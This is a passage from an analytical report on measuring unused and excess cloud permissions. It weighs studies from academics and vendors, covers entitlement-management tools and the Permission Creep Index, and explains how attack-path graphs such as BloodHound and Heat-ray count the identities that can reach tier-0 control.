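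Developers had granted a total of 538,390 permissions, and PrivLess found that the applications required 1,896, or 0.35 percent. Across the 789 applications, the mean was about 682 permissions granted and 2.4 required. (The paper gives 683.37 for the first figure, apparently a slip.) The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1.

The mean is 76 times the median because of wildcards.

| Applications | Number | Mean granted | Total granted | Share of all grants |
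|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without wildcards in their permissions | 605 | 14.72 | About 8,900 | 1.7% |
| With wildcards | 184 | 2,877.62 | About 529,500 | 98.3% |

Less than a quarter of the applications hold 98 percent of the grants, and leaving them out cuts the mean from 682 to about 15. Within that group, a few applications may hold a large share of the grants. Ten had a wildcard that grants every action in every AWS service. In 2022 Unit 42 counted about 300 AWS services and put the average cloud service at 50 actions, which suggests that such a wildcard grants about 15,000 actions. If each of the ten applications had only one function, together they would hold 150,000 grants, more than a quarter of the study's total.

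The choice of catalogue also affects the results. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count 106 actions for `s3:*` in one place and 229 in their case studies. The larger catalogue more than doubles what each `s3:*` wildcard adds to the mean but affects the median much less.

The paper's introduction reports averages of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 required per application. These look like averages per function, since dividing the totals by 1,293 functions gives 416 and 1.47. The numbers differ slightly, perhaps because the introduction's figures come from an earlier run of the analysis.

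Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that 47.7 percent of applications (376) carry excess permissions. That would leave more than half with no excess, yet they also report that only 26.1 percent received permissions closely matching their needs. Their figures for applications with wildcard permissions are even odder. They found excess in only 59.2 percent of these, so about 75 supposedly need everything they hold. At most 20 of those used a wildcard narrower than a whole service, so the other 55 or more would have to need every action in an entire service.

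PrivLess may have found no cloud calls in some applications. Such applications have no ratio of granted to required permissions, so Yeboah-Duako and Datta may have left them out of the 376. They do not say how they treated these applications. If they did leave them out, the true share of applications with excess permissions is higher than 47.7 percent.

The counting method could also produce a large gap in the totals without much excess in the ordinary sense. The case studies add up grants across functions but count each needed permission once. One photo-management application has 18 functions that share a policy of 29 permissions, making 522 grants. The application needed 22 of the 29, since it never called the face-recognition service that accounts for the other seven. The reported reduction is from 522 to 22, or 95.8 percent. Counting needs the same way, as 22 permissions for each of 18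 functions, would give 396 and a reduction of 24 percent.

If the same rule was used for all 789 applications, the medians of 9 and 1 overstate the typical gap. Grants would still be concentrated in applications with wildcards under a different rule, because the difference between 15 and 2,878 is so large.

Two of the other case studies show how the largest totals arise. In a restaurant-ordering application, all 11 functions held every permission in a software deployment service that none of them ever called. Those permissions made up 517 of the application's 570 grants. In a code-sharing application, ten functions held every permission for file storage and image recognition, but only the upload function used either service, and it needed one permission from each. In both cases, a developer could remove almost all of the excess by deleting one or two lines.

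Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested whether the reduced permissions were enough by running the five case-study applications under both the old and new policies. On AWS itself, they report that 21 of 31 functions behaved as before. Six of those failed under both policies, so 15 were seen working with fewer permissions. Most of the rest could not run because of deployment problems. They attribute one failure to the reduction itself, because the tool had missed a call made through third-party code. The new policies blocked every action they were meant to block. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and did not cover the 784 other applications.

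The missed call points to a weakness of the method. PrivLess does not detect requests that reach AWS through some outside libraries or directly over the web, so it will sometimes classify a needed permission as excess. Public code on GitHub may also differ from the code that companies run. One of the five case studies is a starter template for beginners, and the data do not show whether anyone had put the applications into service. The study did not include human users, so it is weak evidence about employees.

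### Who is in the sample

The vendors' samples have a different weakness, since the people in them had already been in contact with a seller. Sonrai's figures, for instance, come from 25 large enterprises, according to SC Media's *Lax cloud resource monitoring exposes sensitive data*.

| Study | What the publisher sells | Sample | Window | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Cloud permission management | Over 150 organizations | Not stated | Over 90% of identities used under 5% of their permissions |
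| Unit 42, 2022 | Cloud security | 680,000 identities | 60 days | 99% of identities had an unused permission |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Cloud permission management | Over 500 risk assessments | 90 days for inactivity | 1% of permissions used |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Cloud permission management | 209 million identities | 90 days for inactivity | 2% of permissions used |
| Sonrai Security, 2024 data | Blocking of unused permissions | 25 large enterprises | 90 days | 92% of identities with sensitive permissions did not use them |
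| Oso and Cyera, 2026 | Permission control, data security | 2.4 million workers | 90 days | 4% of permissions used |
| Veza, 2026 | Access mapping | Millions of identities | 90 days | 38% of accounts dormant |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026 | Nothing | 789 public applications | None, uses code | 0.35% of permissions required |

Microsoft's assessments were part of its sales process. At the end of the 2023 report, Microsoft invites readers to request a trial of its tool and run an assessment. Companies are more likely to accept if they already suspect a problem, which would make the sample worse than average, or if they take security seriously, which would make it better.

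In Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), chief executive Graham Neray says the gap between granted and used permissions is "almost certainly worse" at the average enterprise than at the companies studied, because those companies already invest in access and data security. But in the earlier version of the report, Oso described its customers' access controls as "intentionally designed to grant broad permissions". Such customers could easily have more unused permissions than a company with simpler software.

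Neray was not neutral about the result. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, he recalls promising his staff that he would shave his head if users turned out not to have far more access than they use. Oso also says its research is, to its knowledge, the first on how people use permissions in production, but Microsoft and Unit 42 had published measurements of permission use in 2021 and 2022.

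Selection probably shifts the percentages by less than these doubts suggest. If half of all companies leave 90 percent of their permissions unused and the other half leave 98 percent, the true average is 94 percent. If the worse half is also three times as likely to ask for an assessment, the sample average is 96 percent. If the typical company left only half its permissions unused, vendors would get an average of 96 percent only by assessing almost no typical companies.

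The weight of large customers could matter more, because a few very large companies may supply most of the 209 million identities Microsoft pools. Microsoft does not publish results by company, so a reader cannot tell whether the 2 percent describes most customers or a few very large ones with millions of idle machine accounts.

The broad finding holds despite these objections. Microsoft, Unit 42 and Oso studied different customers and counted in different units, but all found that identities used a small minority of their permissions over two or three months. Yeboah-Duako and Datta also found a large excess of permissions, without using logs or data from any vendor's customers. The exact percentages are much less reliable and make poor benchmarks. A company that measures its own use at 8 percent has no good reason to think it is doing better than Oso's customers at 4 percent, because it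 has almost certainly counted differently.

### Unused and unneeded

Several vendors treat unused permissions as unneeded. Unit 42 writes at one point that 99 percent of identities hold privileges beyond their intended purpose, though it measured only 60 days of use. Oso found that workers opened 9 percent of the sensitive records they could access, and concluded that they have ten times the access they need. Cyera says that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing".

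An example from Oso shows why unused permissions may still be needed. A customer support team of 200 people can open all 50,000 customer records, but in 90 days they open only 4,000, leaving 92 percent untouched. The team cannot know in advance which customers will call. If callers come at random and the company removes access to the untouched records, the team will be unable to help about 92 percent of the people who call in the next quarter. The company could instead safely limit how many records one person may open in a day, or show a record only when its owner has an open request.

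Lack of use is better evidence that someone doesn't need to perform a kind of action than that they don't need access to an individual record. Someone who has not exported the customer list in a year is unlikely to need to tomorrow. Even for kinds of action, a 90-day window will miss most permissions that people use about once a year.

Sonrai Security is more cautious than Cyera about removing unused permissions. It says that finding unused identities takes seconds, but removing their permissions without breaking a job that runs only occasionally takes months, and most teams never have that time. Its method blocks the unused sensitive permissions but keeps the identity, so that someone can request the access again in a chat message. The company reports that customers using this method receive an average of six requests every 90 days.

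Sonrai's figure is better evidence than any log because it comes from taking access away and seeing who complains. If it is right, companies with thousands of identities needed very little of the blocked access in a typical quarter. It could still be too low, because some employees will borrow a colleague's account instead of asking, and a scheduled job that fails at night produces no request until someone notices. A job that runs once a year may not produce a request at all. The figure also covers only sensitive permissions at Sonrai's own customers, so it is weak evidence about everyday access to files and records.

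### Following the same organizations

None of these studies publishes measurements of the same organizations from one year to the next, so they cannot show whether companies are improving. Changes in the group can even make an improvement look like a decline. For example, a vendor might have ten customers who use 4 percent of their permissions on average. A year later, all ten have improved to 6 percent, but 20 new customers have joined at 1 percent, so the vendor's reported average falls to 2.7 percent.

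Help Net Security lists several year-on-year changes reported by Veza that could come from a change in which organizations or applications were measured. Dormant accounts nearly doubled, and accounts with no owner in the personnel records rose by about 40 percent. The share of permissions that Veza rated safe and compliant fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2025, mostly because "ungoverned" permissions, which sit outside a company's central controls, rose from 5 to 28 percent. Veza does not say whether the organizations were the same in both years. Even if they were, customers who connect more applications to Veza's software will expose existing permissions and raise the total, even if nobody has granted new ones.

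The closest thing to a follow-up study is one sentence in Microsoft's 2024 report. Customers who had used its tool since 2022 improved by 21 points on the permissions creep index, a risk score that compares the permissions an identity holds with those it uses and accounts for its access to high-risk resources. Microsoft does not give the number of customers, their starting scores or the spread of results. There is no comparison group of similar companies without the tool, and customers who stopped using it would have dropped out of the calculation. A customer could also improve its score by removing unused permissions, as the tool recommends, even if its staff still needed that access.

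## Cloud entitlement management tools

Companies with thousands of identities usually rely on cloud entitlement management tools, also called cloud infrastructure entitlement management (CIEM) tools. These list the permissions in a company's cloud accounts, check them against the logs and recommend removals. The tools are good at identifying permissions to question, but their summary scores are less useful, because a score can fall while the same number of people can still copy the same data. Vendors' accounts of successful removals tend to leave out what stopped working.

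### Inputs, outputs and the decision to remove

Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, a help page for a since-withdrawn tool, lists the data the tool collected: the permissions assigned to each identity, activity logs, and information about the resources. Entitlement management tools also need group memberships. They use all this data to work out each identity's effective and unused permissions, rank the identities by risk, and draft narrower policies for them.

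Suppose a script that builds a company's sales reports has full access to 50 storage buckets but only reads and writes files in two. A tool with complete logs would put the script high on its list of excess permissions and draft a policy limiting it to those two buckets. An administrator would then have to decide what to do with the draft.

Microsoft's *Phase 2*, a guide to the tool, gives the options for an identity that has been inactive for 90 days. The administrator can revoke its unused permissions, make it read-only, or, if the company still needs it, tag it to remove it from the report. Like AWS's tag for excluding roles, this tag shortens the list without changing anyone's access. Read-only status prevents sabotage, but an intruder who takes over the account may still be able to copy data.

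Tools can also remove permissions automatically. Microsoft offered automated deletion of any permission unused for the past 90 days, which would delete permissions that a year-end job still needs. Gartner, the research firm that defined the CIEM category, noted in a passage Microsoft quoted in 2021 that some organizations would prefer a tool to send proposed changes to another system instead of making them. Another reason for caution is that a tool able to rewrite every identity's policies is one of the most powerful identities in the company.

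Microsoft's tool let people request removed permissions back for a limited period, a form of just-in-time access. A company can also make mistaken removals easier to undo by keeping the old policy and adding a second one that restricts it. Kazdagli and colleagues designed their software this way, so an action goes through only if both policies allow it. They wanted to avoid errors from editing complicated policies, but the design also lets a company restore the old access by deleting the new policy.

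According to Microsoft's help page, deleting an Azure user doesn't remove any older "classic administrator" role they held, so someone has to delete the role assignment separately.

### The Permission Creep Index

The best-known score in this field is the Permission Creep Index, on which Microsoft reported that its customers improved by 21 points. It began at CloudKnox as the Privilege Creep Index. Balaji Parimi founded CloudKnox in 2016, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Balaji Parimi, Founder and CEO, CloudKnox Security*.

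*Continuous permissions rightsizing to ensure least privileges in AWS*, by Mahajan and Neelakandhan, describes how the software scores a cloud account. For each user, the software counts the granted permissions the user is not actively using and the resources the user can reach, which CloudKnox calls resource reach. An account gets a high score if many of its users have broad, unused access.

The index gives most weight to high-risk permissions. Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* lists the ability to modify or delete information among these permissions and divides the scores into three bands.

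| Score | Band | Microsoft's description of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Low | Has few high-risk permissions, uses all permissions held, reaches few resources |
| 34–67 | Medium | Has some high-risk permissions and uses them, or has medium reach |
| 68–100 | High | Has many unused high-risk permissions and high reach |

The manual page gives no formula for combining the inputs, so customers could not recalculate the index or work out why it had changed. Microsoft still told them that tracking the index was all they needed to do to monitor permission use.

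Microsoft's 2021 paper classed more than half of all permissions on the main clouds as high-risk. The manual page's definition of the term mentions modifying and deleting, while Microsoft's 2023 risk report includes permissions that can cause data leakage. If the software followed the narrower definition, an unused right to read every customer file might barely have affected the score, even though a thief could use it to steal data.

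The index can improve without any reduction in risk. For example, an administrator who can delete files in 50 buckets but never does would have a high score. If an intruder steals the administrator's password and deletes some files, the logs will show the permission in use, so by Microsoft's description the score should fall.

The index also hardly changes when access spreads to people who use it. If a company raises the number of staff who can read its customer database from 10 to 100, and all of them open it every day, nobody has an unused permission. But a thief could now get in with any of 100 passwords instead of 10. If a company stopped 200 employees from deleting customer files but still let them read the files, its score would improve and sabotage would be harder, but all 200 could still copy them.

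The dashboard also showed counts, including how many users could perform high-risk actions, how many of those had done so and how many had not. The total number of users who could perform these actions is a better measure than the index, because an administrator who starts using a permission moves from the inactive count to the active one but stays in the total.

### Scoring the data instead of the user

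Unused permissions are only part of the risk. In *Determining Data Risk And Managing Permissions In Computing Environments*, a Microsoft patent application, Waldspurger, Applegate-Swanson and colleagues (2022), including Parimi, propose a score for each resource. The score must rise with the number of identities that have access, even if every identity uses every permission it holds. The inventors argue that a bucket open to 1,000 identities is more likely to be breached than one open to 10.

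Their basic formula treats a bucket as facing *k* threats, each with a small chance β of causing an incident. If the threats are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − β)ᵏ, so the score is

S = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

Each identity with access adds 1 + √U to *k*, where U is the number of actions it may perform on the bucket but doesn't. The square root reflects an assumption that the first few unused permissions add more risk than the last few. An identity with 25 unused actions counts as six threats, and one with 100 counts as 11. Waldspurger and colleagues found a β of 0.0005 plausible because it spreads the scores out, and they do not present it as a measured probability. The scores can therefore be used to rank buckets but not to forecast breaches.

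The company's options below are for a bucket open to 500 identities, each with 100 unused actions, with β set to 0.0005 and the score multiplied by 100.

| Change | Identities with access | Unused actions each | *k* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 | 5,500 | 94 |
| Remove all unused actions | 500 | 0 | 500 | 22 |
| Remove nine identities in ten | 50 | 100 | 550 | 24 |
| Do both | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2 |

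Removing all the unused actions gives a slightly better score than removing 90% of the identities. But if the identities use their access to read files, removing unused actions leaves 500 identities that can copy the bucket, while removing identities leaves 50. A company worried about theft should prefer to remove identities. Waldspurger and colleagues suggest a separate confidentiality score that considers only read actions, which would solve much of this problem.

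They also calculated scores for more than 7,500 buckets belonging to one customer, using the actual grants but assuming how many went unused. The average score was 61 if half the permissions were unused and 24 if none were. Those 24 points come entirely from the number of identities with access, which averaged a few hundred per bucket and reached a few thousand in their preliminary data.

The application also describes adjusting the score for data sensitivity, which introduces another error. If nobody has labeled a bucket, the software can estimate its sensitivity from its settings, for instance by treating encrypted data as more important. The inventors acknowledge that a bucket of sensitive data that someone forgot to encrypt would then get a low rating.

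### Microsoft retires its tool

Microsoft bought CloudKnox in July 2021 (Microsoft, 2022) and renamed the product Microsoft Entra Permissions Management. From July 2022, new customers needed a trial or a paid license, which cost $125 a year for each resource that used computing power or memory.

On 1 April 2025 Microsoft stopped selling the product to most new customers and said it would retire it on 1 October. It later moved the date to 1 November to give customers more time to migrate (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*). In a last notice, Microsoft said it would remove customers automatically on that date unless they had requested an extension (Dadzie, 2025, *11 days remaining*). Support therefore ended on 1 November 2025, though a few customers may have kept the product longer.

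Microsoft named two successors. It directed customers who needed all the features to Delinea, an independent vendor, and continued simpler features in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, its general cloud security product. Goldstein (2025) promised in *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* that all the permission management functions customers relied on there would remain available. Dadzie said specifically that this included the Permission Creep Index, and repeated the assurance on 20 October.

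Six weeks later, Microsoft announced that it was dropping the index. Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* records that the index was removed from the product's recommendations on 2 February 2026 and says that new activity-based logic offers clearer guidance. Customers who had followed Microsoft's advice to track the index lost that measure of progress.

The same update changed how Defender counts inactive identities:

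- It looks for unused role assignments instead of missing sign-ins. An employee who signs in every day but never uses an assigned role can now count as inactive.
- The observation window is 90 days instead of 45, so an identity that has been idle for 60 days no longer counts.
- Identities less than 90 days old are exempt.
- On AWS, the identities of servers and short-lived functions are no longer part of the check.

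The first change tends to raise the count and the other three lower it. A company whose count rose or fell in February 2026 can't tell from the number alone whether anyone's access changed. If it saves a copy of its policies and usage data each month, it can recalculate old figures when a vendor changes the rules.

### One cloud or several

The cloud providers build some of the same functions into their own platforms.

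| Tool | Clouds covered | Period of use examined | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM Access Analyzer | AWS | 1 to 365 days for unused access, up to 90 days for drafting policies | Unused permissions, draft policies, lists of who can reach chosen resources |
| Google Cloud's IAM recommender | Google Cloud | Up to 90 days | Smaller roles that include permissions a model expects the holder to need |
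| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Azure, AWS and Google Cloud | 90 days for inactive identities | Recommendations to remove inactive accounts and reduce permissions |

A provider can draw on its own internal records, as Google does with its authorization logs. But those records cover only its own cloud, so an engineer with accounts on AWS and Azure appears as two unrelated users. Gartner's requirements for CIEM tools include matching accounts across clouds and expressing their permissions in one common model. Independent vendors also sell cross-cloud tools. Tenable advertises one that covers the three main clouds and Kubernetes, which is software for running programs on clusters of machines.

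Products that span several clouds depend on the data each provider makes available. For AWS, Defender uses Amazon's last-accessed data and, if the customer turns on a preview feature, the log of management events. Neither shows which files an identity read. Without the management-event log, Defender can't assess employees who reach AWS through their company's central sign-in. On Google Cloud, it needs a similar log to evaluate anyone. A company that hasn't turned on these logs will get a shorter list of problems and may wrongly conclude that it has fewer.

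### Writing policies from logs

Drafting a smaller policy is harder than finding unused permissions, because the draft has to include every permission the identity needs. Sanders and Yue note in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* that cloud services are diverse and each has its own privileges, which makes the task harder than in previously studied environments.

AWS's policy generator drafts a policy from the customer's activity log. The administrator chooses a role and a range of dates. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* lists limits of 90 days and 25 gigabytes of logs, and at a busy company, 25 gigabytes may cover much less than 90 days. According to *Generating a policy based on access activity*, the draft lists individual actions for some services, such as virtual servers, but for others it names only the service, and the administrator has to fill in the actions.

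The sales-report script falls into the second group, because AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* says the generator does not identify data events such as reading a file in S3. The draft policy would show that the script uses S3 but not what it does there, so a hurried administrator could restore `s3:*` and leave the script with the same set of actions as before. The generator also omits `iam:PassRole`, so a deployment script that hands roles to new servers would stop working if an administrator applied the draft without adding that permission.

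Kazdagli and colleagues looked for a small number of shared groups that would remove most dormant permissions, instead of drafting a policy for each identity. Their data came from departments at eight companies, where policies allowed 1.4 to 29.9 times as many access links as people had used.

Their method has two parts. The first uses constraint programming, a technique in which a solver searches for the best answer that obeys a set of rules. The solver decides which users belong to each new group and which data stores each group may open. Besides preserving past access, the new policies may not allow anything that the old ones did not, or open a type of data, such as credit card numbers, to someone who has never worked with it. Within those rules, the solver maximizes

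(user–store pairs allowed before − pairs allowed after) − penalties

The penalties apply to users who keep more dormant access than the company allows, so the solver can't achieve a good total by leaving one person with nearly everything.

The second part keeps the groups understandable. An administrator can make sense of a group of accountants more easily than a group of unrelated people. The companies had withheld job titles for privacy, so Kazdagli and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that learns from connections, on 6 to 12 months of cloud activity. It placed users who did similar things close together, and the companies confirmed that the resulting clusters approximated job roles well. Whenever the solver put two very different users in one group, the software added a rule to separate them and ran the solver again. At two of the eight companies, the solver found no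 solution once these rules were added.

The solver removed all dormant permissions in every dataset when it could use 50 or more groups, and it usually needed far fewer. This result is less impressive for the smaller companies. The smallest dataset had only 13 users, so even with the 20 groups that Kazdagli and colleagues allowed in most later tests, each user could have had a personal group, which the method was meant to avoid. The largest dataset had 150 users and 40 groups. With 20 groups and a 15-minute limit, the solver removed all dormant permissions in 46.7 percent of 280 artificial datasets modeled on the real ones.

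Removing every dormant permission also shows only that the new policies match past access, because the solver was given the stores each user had opened and the score counted access to any other store as waste. The researchers could have measured breakage by building policies from the first half of the logs and counting the requests in the second half that those policies would have refused. They report no such test, although independent security experts did review the policies.

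Kazdagli and colleagues also simulated attacks in which an intruder takes over one to three accounts. With accounts chosen at random, the new policies cut the number of data stores exposed by 86 to 88 percent in the largest dataset but by only 8 to 22 percent in the smallest. They then simulated an intruder who knows the policies and picks the most useful accounts. For this test, they first removed the 30 percent of users with the most connections, because those users masked the effect of the policies. The new policies then reduced the damage by 41 to 89 percent at three companies and hardly at all at two others. A well-informed intruder would attack the removed users first, so these reductions overstate the protection a company would get without also splitting up its most powerful accounts.

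### Results after removal

Few of these results cover both how much access went away and what stopped working.

| Evidence | Change in access | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| CloudKnox demonstration on AWS | Index fell from 96 to 11 | Not reported |
| Kazdagli and colleagues, simulation | All dormant permissions removed with enough groups | Not tested |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta, five applications | 522 grants cut to 22 in one application | One function failed because of the reduction |
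| Sonrai Security's customers | Not stated | An average of six requests for access every 90 days |
| Microsoft's customers since 2022 | Index improved by 21 points | Not reported |

The CloudKnox demonstration, by Mahajan of AWS and Neelakandhan of CloudKnox, used an account with 14 identities. Their software flagged any user who scored 60 or more, requested a new policy from CloudKnox based on that user's past activity, and applied it automatically. Two users reached that threshold, and reducing their permissions lowered the account's score from 96 to 11. The demonstration shows that the automation works and that two users can be responsible for nearly all of an account's score, but not whether either user later needed a permission that was removed.

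Other accounts are customer testimonials published by the seller. CloudKnox Security's *Case Study* describes Guidewire, an insurance software company that had been tracking permissions with scripts and spreadsheets while its AWS accounts grew from 10 to 250. CloudKnox Security also says that Horsley Bridge Partners "significantly reduced" the number of identities with access to critical resources within weeks, but that phrase doesn't specify how large the reduction was.

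A convincing result would give the number of identities and permissions before and after the removal, along with a breakage rate. That rate depends on whether it is a share of permissions or of employees. If a company removes 10,000 permissions from 500 employees and, over the next year, 45 of them ask for a total of 60 permissions back, the breakage rate is 0.6 percent of permissions or 9 percent of employees. The company should also search its logs for refused access attempts, which would reveal failed jobs that nobody reported. It should repeat the count after a year, since new grants may have replaced the ones it removed.

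### Access the tools miss

Microsoft's retired tool did not cover on-premises systems, which a company runs on its own machines, or hybrids of these with the cloud. A company using such a tool could improve its figures by moving a database from the cloud to its own server, even if more people could open it there.

The tools can also miss access inside applications. Suppose 2,000 employees look up customers through a sales application that reads the database under its own workload identity. The cloud's policies and logs show only one reader, the application. To find the employees, the company has to examine the application's own user list and permissions. Oso measured this kind of access.

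Clusters raise a similar difficulty. Kubernetes has its own permissions, separate from the cloud provider's, and Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* introduces an open-source tool that compares those permissions with their use. Other software that schedules jobs on shared machines can also hide who read the data. If the cluster's identity can read a confidential bucket and jobs run under that identity, anyone allowed to submit a job can write one that copies the bucket. The cloud's log will list the cluster as the reader, and only the scheduler's records will show who submitted the job.

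Copies are the hardest to trace. An analyst may download a customer file to a laptop, or a team may keep a backup with a provider that the company never connected to its entitlement tool. The link that exposed Microsoft's 38 terabytes worked for anyone who had it, so no list of identities could have shown who was able to use it. Amazon's Macie can help by searching S3 buckets for sensitive data such as credit card numbers, so it could find a copy of the customer file in a forgotten bucket but not on the analyst's laptop.

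## Measuring who can reach tier-0 control

Entitlement tools list what each identity may do under its own name. Someone who can take over another identity also gains its permissions, and in tier 0 this indirect access can involve far more people than direct access. Companies on Windows networks often count the members of the administrator groups in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of accounts and computers. A fuller measurement traces control paths backward from tier 0 and counts every identity with a path to it.

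### Administrators who are on no list

Suppose a company's directory lists two administrators. A help-desk clerk can reset one administrator's password and then sign in as that administrator. A second employee edits a policy that applies to a domain controller, so he can change how that machine works. A third runs the system that installs software on the other administrator's laptop, and so controls that laptop. None of the three belongs to an administrator group, yet each could gain the same power as the two administrators.

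An access review would probably approve all three grants, because help-desk staff have to reset passwords and somebody has to install updates. The review considers each grant separately, but the danger comes from what they allow in combination. *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes this as the difference between an access graph, which maps who may use which resource, and an attack graph, which also maps who can take over whom. Its publisher, SpecterOps, sells software that draws attack graphs.

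Its consultants have found companies where every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the users never used those rights. A computer holds the credentials of people who have signed in to it, so anyone who controls a workstation may be able to act as its users, including any tier-0 administrator who has signed in there.

In another case, VMware software that runs virtual machines gave full control to any directory group with a particular name, until VMware changed this in 2024. The group often had only a few members, all IT staff. At several organizations, SpecterOps found that much broader groups, in some cases everyone with an account, had a control path to the group. Servers running this software often host domain controllers, so thousands of people could reach tier 0 through a group that looked well managed.

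Microsoft advises companies to let only tier-0 accounts manage other tier-0 accounts. It also warns against using the ordinary identity management system to manage administrator accounts, because that system would then need administrator rights over the whole network. A company that followed this advice would remove the help-desk clerk's power, but it would need a map of control paths to check whether it had succeeded.

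### Searching backward from tier 0

The map is a graph in which each point, or node, is an identity, a group or a machine. An arrow, or edge, from A to B means that A can control B. If A can control B and B can control C, then A can control C, so any chain of edges that ends in tier 0 is a control path to it.

To find everyone with such a path, an analyst starts with the set of tier-0 nodes, adds every node that has an edge into the set, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. The software examines each edge only once, so the search is practical even on graphs with millions of edges. It also works from any other starting point, such as the storage that holds an AI model's weights. Exposure is then

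exposure = identities with a control path to tier 0 ÷ all identities

The invented company below has ten nodes. Eight are identities, and the other two are machines, a domain controller and the day administrator's laptop.

| This node | Controls this node | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Day administrator | Domain controller | The administrator group includes this person |
| Night administrator | Domain controller | The administrator group includes this person |
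| Policy editor | Domain controller | The editor can change a policy that applies to it |
| Help-desk clerk | Night administrator | The clerk can reset the password |
| Laptop | Day administrator | The day administrator signs in there |
| Update account | Laptop | The account installs software on it |
| Contractor | Update account | The contractor can reset its password |
| Finance manager | Accountant | The manager can reset the password |

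The search starts at the domain controller. The first round adds the two administrators and the policy editor, the second adds the clerk and the laptop, the third adds the update account, and the fourth adds the contractor. The fifth round adds nothing, because the finance manager's only edge leads to the accountant, who controls nobody. Six of the eight identities can reach tier 0, so exposure is 75 percent, while the administrator group contains only two of the eight, or 25 percent.

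Suppose the day administrator stops using the laptop and signs in only on a separate machine that no one else manages. This removes the edge from the laptop to the day administrator, so the update account and the contractor lose their path to tier-0 control. Four identities can still reach it, and exposure falls to 50 percent, although nobody has lost a permission and the group still has two members.

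Removing the clerk's edge instead would have left five identities with a path. The effect of removing any edge depends on the rest of the graph. If the update account also installed software on a laptop that the night administrator used, moving only the day administrator to a separate machine would leave all six identities with a path. The move would still be useful, but the count would not fall until the company also dealt with the second laptop. The company therefore has to repeat the whole search after each change, because subtracting the paths it thinks it has closed can give the wrong answer.

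### How BloodHound Enterprise reports exposure

BloodHound is SpecterOps' software for building and searching these graphs. The first version came out in 2016, and according to Risky Business' *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise*, security testers have long used the free edition to find paths. The paid Enterprise edition, which is for defenders, collects data on accounts, groups, permissions, policies and logins, rebuilds the graph continually, and reports how exposure changes.

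SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* defines exposure as the number or percentage of principals in an environment that can reach a privileged asset. A principal is anything that can sign in and hold permissions, including computers as well as users. According to SpecterOps' *Graph view*, the calculation covers only principals outside the protected zone, so it excludes the administrators themselves.

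By these rules the invented company has ten principals, and five of them count as exposed: the policy editor, the clerk, the update account, the contractor and the laptop. Exposure would be 50 percent by BloodHound's method, compared with 75 percent under the formula above. After the day administrator changes machines, two principals are still exposed, or 20 percent. Exposure falls under both methods, but a company can't compare a figure from one with a figure from the other.

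BloodHound also identifies choke points, the edges that lead directly into tier 0 from outside. Every attack path into tier 0 from outside must cross one. The invented company has three. One principal can reach tier 0 through the policy editor's edge, one through the clerk's, and three through the laptop's, so the laptop should come first. SpecterOps' *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management* (2022) contrasts this ranking with tools that give each type of misconfiguration a fixed severity regardless of how many accounts could use it.

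A choke point's exposure shows how many principals could use that edge, which may be more than the number that would lose their path to tier 0 if the company removed it. If the same 400 accounts can use either of two choke points, closing one leaves all 400 with a path through the other.

Three features of the product affect how a manager should read its totals:

- According to SpecterOps' *Analysis Process*, the software produces one choke-point view per environment, such as a single Windows domain or Azure tenant. An employee with an account in each appears in both, so adding the counts overstates the number of people.
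- Administrators can mark a finding as an accepted risk instead of fixing it. A fall in open findings may therefore mean that someone accepted them. SpecterOps itself recommends tracking the share of paths that a company fixes against the share it accepts or defers.
- A manager whose account covers only some environments may not see findings from the others.

The Protection Score, a newer measure that appeared in September 2026, is the percentage of objects in a zone that have no attack path findings (SpecterOps, 2026). At the invented company, the zone contains the domain controller and the two administrators, and all three have an incoming path, so the score is zero. Moving the day administrator to a separate machine raises it to 33 percent, but the policy editor can still control the domain controller, and through it every account on the network. An object that one person can reach also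 lowers the score as much as one that 10,000 people can reach, so the score can't replace the exposure count.

If the graph includes only active roles, making administrators eligible for just-in-time access removes their paths from it, just as it lowers a count of standing administrators. Help Net Security's *BloodHound 8.0 debuts with major upgrades in attack path management* reports that BloodHound Enterprise now shows roles in Microsoft's just-in-time system, so that teams can see paths they believe they have closed. An eligible identity belongs in the exposure count unless someone else has to approve its requests. If someone does, that approver also has some control over the role.

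### Heat-ray

Microsoft researchers made this kind of measurement well before BloodHound existed. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied one unnamed organization with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. The researchers combined 8.5 days of logins from March 2007 with group memberships and administrator rights to build a graph of about 352,000 nodes and 4.5 million edges.

They searched forward from random machines, instead of backward from tier 0, to learn how far an intruder could spread from an ordinary computer. They argued that protecting a few valuable machines is not enough when an intruder could take over a large number of desktops. Of 1,000 sampled machines, 981 had a path to more than 1,000 others.

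Dunagan and colleagues' graph ignored when each login happened, as if people repeatedly signed in to the same machines. To check whether this exaggerated the problem, they also assumed the opposite, that no login was repeated and an intruder could use each one only at the moment it occurred. From the median of 100 starting machines, an intruder could still reach more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

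Heat-ray, their software, looked for small sets of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. It tried to minimize

cost of the edges removed ÷ pairs of machines separated

Removing an edge could interfere with people's work, and nobody could rate that disruption by hand for millions of edges, so Heat-ray estimated it from an administrator's decisions. If the administrator refused to remove an edge, the software treated the refusal as evidence that the disruption outweighed the benefit, and it raised its estimate for similar edges. In rounds three to eight, a version without this learning left on average 21 percent more machines from which an intruder could reach 1,000 others.

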